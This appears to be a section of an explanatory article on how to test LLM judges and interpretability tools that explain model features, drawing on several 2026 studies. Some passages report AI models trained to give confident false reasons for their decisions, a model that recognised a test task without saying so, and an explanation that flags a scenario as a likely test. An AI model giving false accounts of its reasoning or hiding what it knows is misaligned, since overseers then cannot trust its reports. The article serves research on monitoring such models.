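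The judge saw 40 pairs of explanations. In each pair, one explanation came from a case where the model had been swayed, and the other from a case where it had given the same answer without being swayed. The judge had to pick the swayed case, so guessing would be right half the time. It did very well when Sood added a sentence naming the influence, but its accuracy fell substantially as he removed this help.

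Sood then added to every swayed explanation a word that appeared in none of the others. A judge that used this word could have scored 100%. Over five runs with different pairs, the actual judge scored 43.0% on the Qwen explanations and 70.5% on the Gemma ones. If it found no sign of influence in the explanations, nobody could tell whether the sign was absent or the judge had missed it. Sood stopped using the judge and relied on a simple classifier that counts words.

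The classifier's results suggest that there was a difference between swayed and unswayed cases to find. It separated them with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.92 on the data the judge's pairs came from. AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random swayed case above a random unswayed one, so 0.5 is guessing. However, the classifier could use the model's answer as a clue, and the judge could not, because both cases in each pair had the same answer.

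The planted word may also have been an unfair test. If the judge received each pair separately, with no explanation of what the word meant, it could have detected the word but had no information about which case it marked. Sood allows that his set-up may be at fault, not the judge. A better test would plant a change that is relevant to the question. The invented team would do this by making one explanation wrong about the feature, as in the control pairs with a known better answer.

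The team can also test the judge on a set of pairs with a known overall win rate. It takes 200 pairs of explanations, damages the old method's explanation in 130 of them and the new method's in the other 70, and runs the judge as usual. The new method should win 65% of the pairs. A judge that is right 80% of the time would pick the new method in about 59%. If the judge picks it in close to 50%, it would probably miss a real improvement of the same size.

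### Measuring the noise floor

A judge can also find a difference where there is none. *The Model Organism Lottery* measures this noise floor by applying each judge to models with a different quirk from the one it looks for. For instance, the judge that looks for signs of a preference for Italian food should find almost none in models trained to bring up submarines.

The floor depended heavily on the method being tested. Scores for the logit lens, which extracts the words that an activation most strongly promotes, were often below the floor, so they were not evidence that the method had found the quirk. The researchers excluded results below the floor when they compared the most and least interpretable models.

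The floor was very low for activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. This is possibly because a second model had to guess the quirk from the oracle's answers before a judge saw the guess. A few common words about food could raise a logit lens score by accident, but the second model is unlikely to guess a quirk about submarines by accident. The low floor made even small scores informative, such as the 4.8% average accuracy for one group of models that had learned their quirks from other models' outputs.

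The same study also tested its behaviour judge on ordinary models that had no quirk. The judge reported the quirk in 0.02% of their responses on unrelated topics, which the researchers attribute to mistakes by the judge and a few unsuitable prompts. For trained models it reported the quirk in 0.14% of responses, which is low but clearly above the rate for ordinary models.

For the invented team, the fully shuffled control pairs provide the noise floor. If the new method wins 58% of them, its 57.5% win rate on the real pairs could be entirely due to style. The team shouldn't just subtract one figure from the other, though, because style may matter less when one explanation clearly fits the passages. Twenty shuffled pairs are also too few. Even with 200, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points.

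### Correcting for the judge's errors

Random mistakes pull the judge's reported share towards 50%, and a formula can correct for this. Let $\theta$ be the share of features for which the new explanation really is better. Let $a$ be the judge's accuracy on those features, and $b$ its accuracy on features where the old explanation is better. The judge chooses the new explanation when it is right about the first group and wrong about the second, so the share it reports is

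$$w = \theta a + (1 - \theta)(1 - b) .$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the correction:

$$\theta = \frac{w + b - 1}{a + b - 1} .$$

If Claude is right 80% of the time on both sides, its 60% implies

$$\theta = \frac{0.60 + 0.80 - 1}{0.80 + 0.80 - 1} = \frac{0.40}{0.60} \approx 67\% .$$

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The formula assumes that one explanation is always better and that the judge always picks one. The team can apply it to the 150 features with decisive verdicts if it also measures the judge's accuracy only on labelled pairs with decisive verdicts. The result then describes only those 150 features, not all 200.

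If $a + b = 1$, the formula's denominator is zero and the judge's verdicts can't be corrected. For example, a judge that picks the new explanation 90% of the time whatever the evidence has $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.1$, so its verdicts contain no information about which explanation is better. If the correction gives a share above 100% or below 0%, the accuracies probably don't apply to the features in the comparison, or the team measured them on too few pairs.

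### Unequal errors can invent a gain

Now suppose the two methods are equally good, so each has the better explanation for half the features. Claude likes the detail in the new explanations. It is right 85% of the time when the new explanation is better, but only 65% of the time when the old one is. It reports

$$0.5 \times 0.85 + 0.5 \times 0.35 = 60\% .$$

This is the same result as before, but now there is no improvement at all.

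A single accuracy figure makes matters worse. If the team tests Claude on equal numbers of both kinds of pair, it will find that Claude is right 75% of the time. Using 75% for both $a$ and $b$ turns the reported 60% into 70%, further from the true 50%. With the separate figures, the formula gives the right answer:

$$\theta = \frac{0.60 + 0.65 - 1}{0.85 + 0.65 - 1} = 50\% .$$

Unequal errors can also hide a gain. If the judge prefers short explanations and the two accuracies are reversed, the judge will pick the new method for only 45% of features even when it is better for 60%.

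When the methods are equally good, the reported share differs from 50% by half the difference between the two accuracies, $(a - b)/2$. The alternative annotator test doesn't measure this difference, because it pools all the items. A judge can pass the test and still favour one method, so the team has to measure accuracy separately for each side.

### How many labelled pairs this takes

The next table assumes the team measures 80% accuracy on both sides and observes a 60% share on 150 decisive features. The middle column shows the 95% interval for the corrected share. The last column shows how far unequal errors could still move the result from 50% if the methods were equally good.

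| Labelled pairs on each side | Interval for the corrected 67% | Possible false gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41% to 92% | 12.4 points |
| 50 | 48% to 86% | 7.8 points |
| 100 | 50% to 83% | 5.5 points |
| 200 | 52% to 81% | 3.9 points |
| 500 | 53% to 80% | 2.5 points |

With 20 pairs on each side, unequal errors could account for the entire 60% result. About 100 on each side is a reasonable minimum for a result of this size, but it would not rule out a false gain if the reported share were 55%. Beyond 200 on each side, extra labels help little because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from having only 150 features. The 20 control pairs of each kind in the team's original plan can catch a judge that fails completely, but they are too few to measure its accuracy. A judge that gets 16 of 20 right could have a true accuracy from about 58% to 92%.

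Each labelled pair must contain one explanation from each method, because the team is testing whether the judge treats the methods differently. The team can damage one of the two explanations, as it did for the control pairs. For the debt feature, it could change the new explanation to "money that someone has saved, such as deposits, pensions and emergency funds", so that "references to money" becomes the better description. It could instead change the old explanation to "references to food".

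Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, and the second change above certainly is. If one method's planted errors were much easier to spot than the other's, that alone would make the judge's accuracies on the two methods look unequal. The team should damage both methods' explanations to a similar degree and have people label some real pairs too.

Labeling real pairs takes a lot of work. If people agree on about two thirds of them, as in *Who Judges Matters*, and the old explanation is better in a third of the agreed pairs, the team has to label about 450 pairs to get 100 in which people agree that the old explanation is better. The pairs people agree on are also likely to be the easy ones, so the judge will probably be more accurate on them than on the rest.

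## What a judge's preference cannot show

Suppose the invented team's judge is blind to which method wrote each explanation, is unrelated to the scorer, and nearly always picks the explanation that fits the passages better. It is still shown only the passages and where the feature was active in them, not what the target model then does with the feature. An explanation can therefore describe exactly when a feature is active but be wrong about what the feature does.

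A preference is also relative. If a feature responds to an incoherent mix of text, neither explanation is right, but the judge may still prefer one of them.

### Two explanations that fit every passage

Take the debt feature again, with two new explanations:

- **A:** money that someone owes, which the model uses to keep track of who the debtor is
- **B:** money that someone owes, which the model uses to predict that a payment date is coming

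Both explanations make the same claim about when the feature is active, so no set of passages can distinguish between them. A judge should call a tie, but might prefer A because tracking a debtor sounds like something a language model needs to do.

To find out which is right, the team has to switch the feature off. At each token it takes the activation $x$ and subtracts the feature's contribution:

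$$x' = x - h_j d_j .$$

Here $h_j$ is how strongly feature $j$ is active and $d_j$ is its direction, the $j$-th column of $W_D$. The target model then continues from $x'$. The table gives invented probabilities for two prompts.

| Prompt | Continuation | Feature on | Feature off |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ana borrowed money from Ben. The person who owes money is" | "Ana" | 90% | 89% |
| "Ana borrowed money from Ben and must repay it by" | a day or date | 70% | 25% |

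Explanation A predicts a large drop in the first row and B predicts one in the second, so the result favours B. The team would need many more prompts, and it should also subtract a random vector of the same length, because any disturbance might make dates less likely. If neither probability had changed, the result would have been ambiguous, because the model might not use the feature in these prompts, or other features might make up for its loss by carrying the same information.

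Most feature labels, including the team's original two, describe only when a feature is active. A judge with good passages can assess that claim. Readers make the error later, when they take the label "money that someone owes" to mean that the feature makes the model reason about debts.

### Plausibility, source support, predictive use and faithfulness

An explanation can be good or bad in several respects, and each needs its own test.

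| Property | Question | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Does the explanation seem right to a reader? | Ask people or a judge |
| Source support | Does the text state or imply its claims? | Check each claim against the text |
| Predictive use | Does it help someone predict activations or behaviour? | Compare predictions made with and without it |
| Faithfulness | Is it true of what the target model computes? | Change the computation, or plant a rule and see whether the explanation matches it |

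A judge that checks fresh passages and near misses measures more than plausibility, because it can reject a fluent explanation that doesn't fit. But it doesn't measure faithfulness in the sense used here. Some papers define the word more loosely. *DECODE*, for example, calls an explanation faithful if it matches the feature's activation pattern, and both A and B meet that standard.

A detail can have support in the source without helping to reconstruct the activation, and the reverse is also possible. The invented names that Lek and colleagues found had no source support, but they may have helped to reconstruct the activation.

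A claim that the source does not support may also be true of the model. Suppose an email asks a model to move company funds to an unfamiliar account, and a natural language autoencoder's explanation includes "this scenario looks artificial and is probably a test". The email contains no such statement, so a judge that compares claims with the source would have to mark the claim unsupported. But the model could have inferred it from odd details in the email, and it would then be the most valuable sentence in the explanation.

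The source can't show whether the model took the odd details as signs of a test. The team could remove those details and see whether the model behaves differently. A change would show that the details affect its behavior, but not that the model had interpreted them that way.

The opposite case is an explanation that is well supported but leaves out the cause. Sood's results with a word-counting classifier show this on survey questions that put pressure on the model, for example by claiming that most people had chosen a certain option. The classifier could identify the model's answer with an AUROC of at least 0.98 and, where Sood could measure it, the direction of the pressure with an AUROC of at least 0.81. Its AUROC was only 0.58 to 0.60 for identifying whether the pressure had changed the answer, where 0.5 is guessing.

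At least some of the missing information was in the activations. For the claim about what most people chose, a classifier trained on the activations reached 0.859, and one trained on the explanations reached 0.577. The gap was less than 0.1 when the pressure came from a persona with a stated opinion. The activation classifier also had the advantage of being trained for this one question. A source-support judge would still approve these explanations, because the pressure is in the prompt and the answer is in the output.

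According to Sood, the link is missing because the training objective never rewarded it. When he added a sentence to each explanation saying whether the pressure had worked, true sentences helped the reconstructor no more than false ones.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) makes a related distinction between identification and discrimination. In its identification test, a model matched an account to the right activation among 40 in 95.0% of cases, compared with 2.5% by chance. Passing this test requires enough detail to tell activations apart, but not discrimination, the ability to tell a true account from a fluent rival with one false claim. The paper conjectures that training on reconstruction doesn't provide this ability.

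An accurate reconstruction may still miss what matters for behaviour. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) edits a model's activations to imitate the effect of a changed prompt. Matching the model's output probabilities reproduced the changed behaviour better than matching the activations did.

### Comparing explanations with those of human experts

If researchers have already found by experiment what parts of a model do, a team could compare new explanations with those findings. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tried this on six published circuit analyses in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. A circuit is a set of components that perform one task together. In the best-known example, GPT-2 completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Most of the components are attention heads, which move information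 from one token to another.

An agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 received the list of components in each circuit and had to explain what each one did. It could see which tokens a head attended to, translate internal states into likely next words, and replace a component's output with its output on a different prompt. It used an average of 14.2 tool calls per component, then grouped components with similar roles. GPT-5, the judge, matched each explanation to a published one.

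The agent appeared competitive with the experts but did not match them consistently. Overall, it did no better than a simpler system in which Claude received a fixed set of experimental results and answered in one pass. On closer inspection, Haklay and colleagues found several reasons to distrust the comparison.

The published explanation may be incomplete or subjective. An earlier study had described one attention head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that reported this accurately could lose marks for disagreeing with the published explanation.

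**The score does not reflect how the agent found its answer.** The agent wrote new prompts to test its ideas, for example by replacing Mary and John with a company and its client. The one-pass system could not do this. If both reached the same final explanation, they got the same score.

**The model may remember the answer.** When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the Mary and John circuit, it listed the heads and their roles without running any experiments. Its familiarity with the circuit was easy to miss because it did not mention during the analysis that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations avoided the published terms. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of recalling the circuit.

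**The model may guess well.** Claude did not say it knew the other published findings, but it could often infer plausible roles from the task alone. Few circuits have published analyses, and the tasks are simple, so there are not many reasonable answers.

Haklay and colleagues tested how much the systems relied on memory by mixing the experimental results with scrambled versions. Accuracy on the Mary and John task fell sharply once more than 70% of the mixture was scrambled, so the systems were not relying on memory alone. With less scrambling, accuracy hardly fell, either because the systems filled the gaps from memory or because they could still detect the pattern.

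A blind judge trained on text about the model under study may prefer the explanation that resembles a published one, even when it isn't told which method produced it. This is a reason to be careful with GPT-2 and other heavily studied models.

As an alternative, Haklay and colleagues proposed a test that needs no human explanations. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output. The distance between heads $h_1$ and $h_2$ is

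$$\operatorname{dist}(h_1,h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{KQ}} + \sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{OV}}\right).$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much the next-token probabilities change. The first term comes from swapping the weights that determine where a head attends, and the second from swapping the weights that determine what it passes on. A silhouette score compares each head's distance from its own group with its distance from the nearest other group. The score ranges from −1 to 1, and higher is better.

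On the Mary and John task in GPT-2, the experts' groups scored 0.21, the agent's averaged 0.03 and random groups averaged −0.28. Groups that scored higher also agreed more closely with the experts' groups (a rank correlation of 0.74), but for the same task in Pythia that correlation was only 0.03. The test checks only which heads belong together, so a group could score well even if its description were completely wrong. Haklay and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept.

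### What the explainer could have guessed

Guessing is also a problem for explanations of activations. An explainer may recognise the topic from an activation and fill in the rest from general knowledge. Sood cites Li and colleagues, who found that many benchmarks for such explanations can be solved without the target model's activations.

*Prediction, Explanation, or Over-interpretation?* (Bai, 2026) tested whether explanations could predict a story that the target model had not yet written. Bai took explanations from a natural language autoencoder for every token of each story prompt, had a language model extract predictions from them, and removed any that only restated the prompt. Of the rest, 60.8% matched the story. Some of these correct predictions may have depended little on the activations, because anyone could guess that a story about a lighthouse keeper will include a storm.

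Bai also tested activation oracles. A model with no training in reading activations correctly answered a non-trivial share of questions about the future story. After training, an oracle for Gemma 2 9B did about as well as a model trained to answer from the prompt alone, so activations seemed to add little on this task. But open-ended stories are an unusual test, and neither the oracles' original training nor the autoencoder's was designed for predicting them.

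*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) examines four cases in which natural language autoencoders had helped researchers find the cause of a model's behaviour. In one, the model replied in Russian to an English prompt, and the cause was malformed training data. Karvonen and colleagues gave two older Claude models only a description of each behaviour and asked for five possible causes. For every case and both models, the reported cause was among the first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. The autoencoders may still have helped researchers choose between possible causes, and four cases are too few to say how often their explanations add something new.

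As a control, the team could have a model write explanations from the source text alone, or give the verbalizer an activation from a different text. If the blind judge rates these explanations as highly as the real ones, its approval isn't evidence that the real ones convey anything from the activation. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) includes two related checks, one for whether an oracle does more than read off the tokens and another for whether it invents specific details.

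### Agreement among three explainers

Another approach is to have several models explain the same feature and trust what they agree on. *DECODE* does this for 16,384 features of Gemma 2 9B, with Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as explainers. Its software splits the explanations into phrases, groups phrases with similar meanings, and calculates

$$S = \frac{1}{3}\sum_k \frac{e_k - 1}{2}\, w_k .$$

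Here $e_k$ is the number of explainers that contributed to group $k$, and $w_k$ is the total weight of the phrases in that group. Each explainer has a weight of 1, divided equally among its phrases. If all three explainers write "money owed", $S$ is 1. If two write "money owed" and the third writes "legal deadlines", $S$ is 1/3.

*DECODE* borrows the idea from studies in which several people code the same interviews. It assumes that agreement is a sign of reliability but acknowledges that agreement may come from shared biases, so it also shows three automatic scores for each explanation.

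Three interpretability researchers used the system. One found that the explainers had agreed on a misleading description of a feature, "careful examination of records", which did not fit several of the passages when the researcher reread them. Another read the agreed descriptions before the passages and later reversed three verdicts, which the paper attributes to anchoring on those descriptions. In one case, the researcher had searched for the agreed idea of "missing", found few matches and rejected the explanation, but later found the idea in phrases such as "citation omitted".

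Agreement on single features can also hide a problem with how the autoencoder has divided up concepts. One feature responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not to "state", which had its own feature. Both explanations were accurate, and the boundary between the features could be recognized as arbitrary only by comparing them, which a judge that sees one feature at a time cannot do.

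The automatic scores were not a reliable safeguard either. In a set of 233 features, a rule based only on default thresholds classed 58% of those with no coherent pattern as well explained. One of the paper's authors assigned the reference labels in consultation with Claude Opus 4.8, so the labels are not independent ground truth.

Agreement between explainers, like a judge's preference, does not show that an explanation is faithful. All three explainers could correctly write "money that someone owes" for the debt feature, which would give an $S$ of 1 but would not show how the model uses the feature.

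### Predicting behaviour under changed prompts

Explanations should help people predict what a model will do, and researchers can test this without asking anyone which explanation is better. Karvonen and colleagues looked for unexpected behaviour in models' responses to real user prompts, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a function called `randomNum(max, min)` in 26 of 30 responses. When they renamed the parameters to `a` and `b`, it did so in 1 of 30, which showed that the original names had caused the mistake.

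For each behaviour, the researchers converted up to four of their experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurred. They counted a claim as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and false if the edit changed it by 15 points or less. Claude Opus 4.8 read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. It then made the estimate again using one of three tools: an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder, or a sparse autoencoder with automatically written labels.

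None of the tools improved the predictions. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, the AUROC fell by 0.005 with the activation oracle, 0.012 with the natural language autoencoder and 0.005 with the sparse autoencoder, and all three 95% intervals included zero. The results were similar when the target model was Qwen3-8B, and when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions.

The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit changed and the resulting behaviour. But the natural language autoencoder explicitly linked them as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the claims whose edit changed the behaviour. A judge could find such explanations relevant and well supported, even though they leave out the information needed for the prediction.

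The same study also trained models to explain their own behaviour in words. These explanations improved the predictions of weak models but misled strong ones, because their confident, specific claims about edits were often wrong.

This test covers only behaviour that researchers can change with a clean edit to the prompt, which leaves out many of the cases where people most want to look inside a model. Some edits may have effects that nobody could predict without running them, so the best possible score is unknown. Language models also chose the behaviours, filtered the claims and decided whether each response showed the behaviour. A tool that adds nothing beyond the conversation itself in this test may still be accurate. In earlier studies, the same kinds of tools helped find quirks that researchers had deliberately trained into models.

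### Intervening on the feature

Switching a feature off tests whether the model needs it in a given prompt. Researchers can also amplify the feature, called steering, and see what the model writes. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) used steering to check features chosen by AI agents. Ten agents each received 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text or tax filing, and had to find the best feature for each among 131,072 in Gemma 2 9B. The researchers compared the agents' choices with reference features selected by experts.

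The first measure was selectivity, or how well the feature's activity separated texts about the concept from similar and unrelated texts. The best agent scored 92.91, compared with 98.92 for the experts' features, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance or worse. For the second measure, GPT-4o rated from 0 to 4 how relevant the model's output was to the concept. The score is

$$25\,\max\big(0,\ a - \max(b, c)\big),$$

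where $a$ is the average rating with the feature amplified, $b$ the rating with no change and $c$ the rating after a push of the same size in a random direction. The best agent scored 31.47 and the experts' features 57.75. These correspond to gains of about 1.3 and 2.3 points on GPT-4o's scale.

A feature can reliably indicate that a text is about a concept and still do little to make the model write about it. An explanation based on where the feature is active doesn't show how much the feature affects what the model writes.

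The design partly explains the gap between agents and experts, because the agents could measure activations but couldn't try steering before they submitted a feature. Tan and colleagues were testing the choice of features rather than explanations of them. Steering strongly with a feature may have effects that the feature doesn't have at its normal strength, and GPT-4o's ratings could be wrong.

The matching test by Gur-Arieh and colleagues is closer to what the invented team needs. If a judge picks out the amplified feature's text more often with the new explanations than with the old ones, the new explanations better describe the feature's effect on output. The test still wouldn't distinguish explanation A from explanation B. To do that, the team needs prompts about debtors and payment dates.

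### Models with a known rule

Nobody fully knows how an ordinary model computes its answers, but researchers can train a model to follow a rule they choose. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) made 720 such models from Gemma 2 2B. Each model reads ten facts about a case, such as the level of oversight and whether logging is on, and answers yes or no. Its hidden rule uses one to four of those facts.

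Some of the models learned to give only the answer. Others also learned to state the true reason, and a third set learned to confidently state a false one, citing facts the rule doesn't use. For example, a model that decides by oversight, logging and risk might say it decided by user authorisation and trust score. Both kinds of reason are fluent and specific, so a judge that saw one decision and its stated reason would have little basis for telling whether the reason was true.

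GPT-5.1 then received ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the model's stated reason or the output of one interpretability tool, and wrote a guess at the rule behind them. GPT-4.1 applied that rule to 90 new cases. The table shows the percentage of its predictions that matched the model's decisions.

| Added to the ten decisions | Models without reasons | Models with true reasons | Models with false reasons |
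|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reason | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Labelled autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

The stated reason was the most helpful addition when it was true and the least helpful when it was false. Relevance patching and gradients, which estimate how much each part of the input affects the decision, helped whether or not the stated reason was true. Autoencoder features with written labels did not help, and adding circuit tracing was as much as 2.3 points worse than adding nothing. The 90% intervals extend about 2 points either side, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

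Zhong and colleagues also found that whether a fact was part of the rule explained a further 56% of the variance in relevance patching's scores, but only 0.1% of the variance in the autoencoder method's. The scores from two other methods that didn't help depended mostly on which fact was being scored, rather than on whether the model used it.

The paper also derives a limit on how much any tool can add:

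$$\text{gain in accuracy} \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)} .$$

$I$ is the information that the tool's output $W$ gives about the decision $Y$ beyond what the ten examples $D$, the stated reason $V$ and the new case $X$ already give. If $W$ only repeats information already in $D$, $V$ and $X$, the possible gain is zero, so a test of an interpretability tool needs a baseline without the tool.

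To have a known answer, *Pando* uses artificial models. Real models don't make decisions from ten labelled facts, and a 2-billion-parameter model may not represent larger ones. The autoencoders were existing ones for Gemma, so they may have missed what the extra training added. Accuracy also depended on how well GPT-5.1 could use each tool's output. With the most complex rules, accuracy was only 57–61% for every method that used a language model. A tool's success or failure on *Pando* may therefore not predict how well it works on real models.

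### Why use a judge at all?

Cost is one reason for the invented team to use a judge, even though these tests are closer to what it wants to know. A prompt with twelve short passages and two explanations might be 700 tokens long. At the Opus prices that Karvonen and colleagues list, two verdicts with a 50-token reason each would cost about one cent, or roughly $95 for 10,000 features. Each of their investigations explained a single behaviour and cost about $1.90, so the same $95 would pay for 50 investigations. Switching features off can take little compute, but someone has to work out what each explanation predicts and write prompts to test it.

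A judge also catches faults that causal tests can miss. If switching off the debt feature makes the model write less about money, the result fits both "references to money" and "financial matters" as labels. A judge that sees the ticket prices among the near misses can tell that both are too broad. A judge asked about clarity would also notice if a label were a list of forty trigger words, which might help a model make good predictions but be useless to a person.

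The other tests also use language models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 counted behaviours for Karvonen and colleagues, GPT-4o rated the steered text in *SAEScientist-Bench*, and GPT-5.1 inferred the rules in *Pando*. These models had narrower tasks than choosing the better explanation, but they could still make mistakes that affect the result.

The team can therefore run the judge on all 200 features and test interventions on perhaps 20 of them. It should choose those 20 at random, because the features the judge was most confident about may also have the most predictable effects. Before switching off any feature, the team should write down what the old and new explanations each predict, because a vague explanation can easily be read as having predicted whatever happened.
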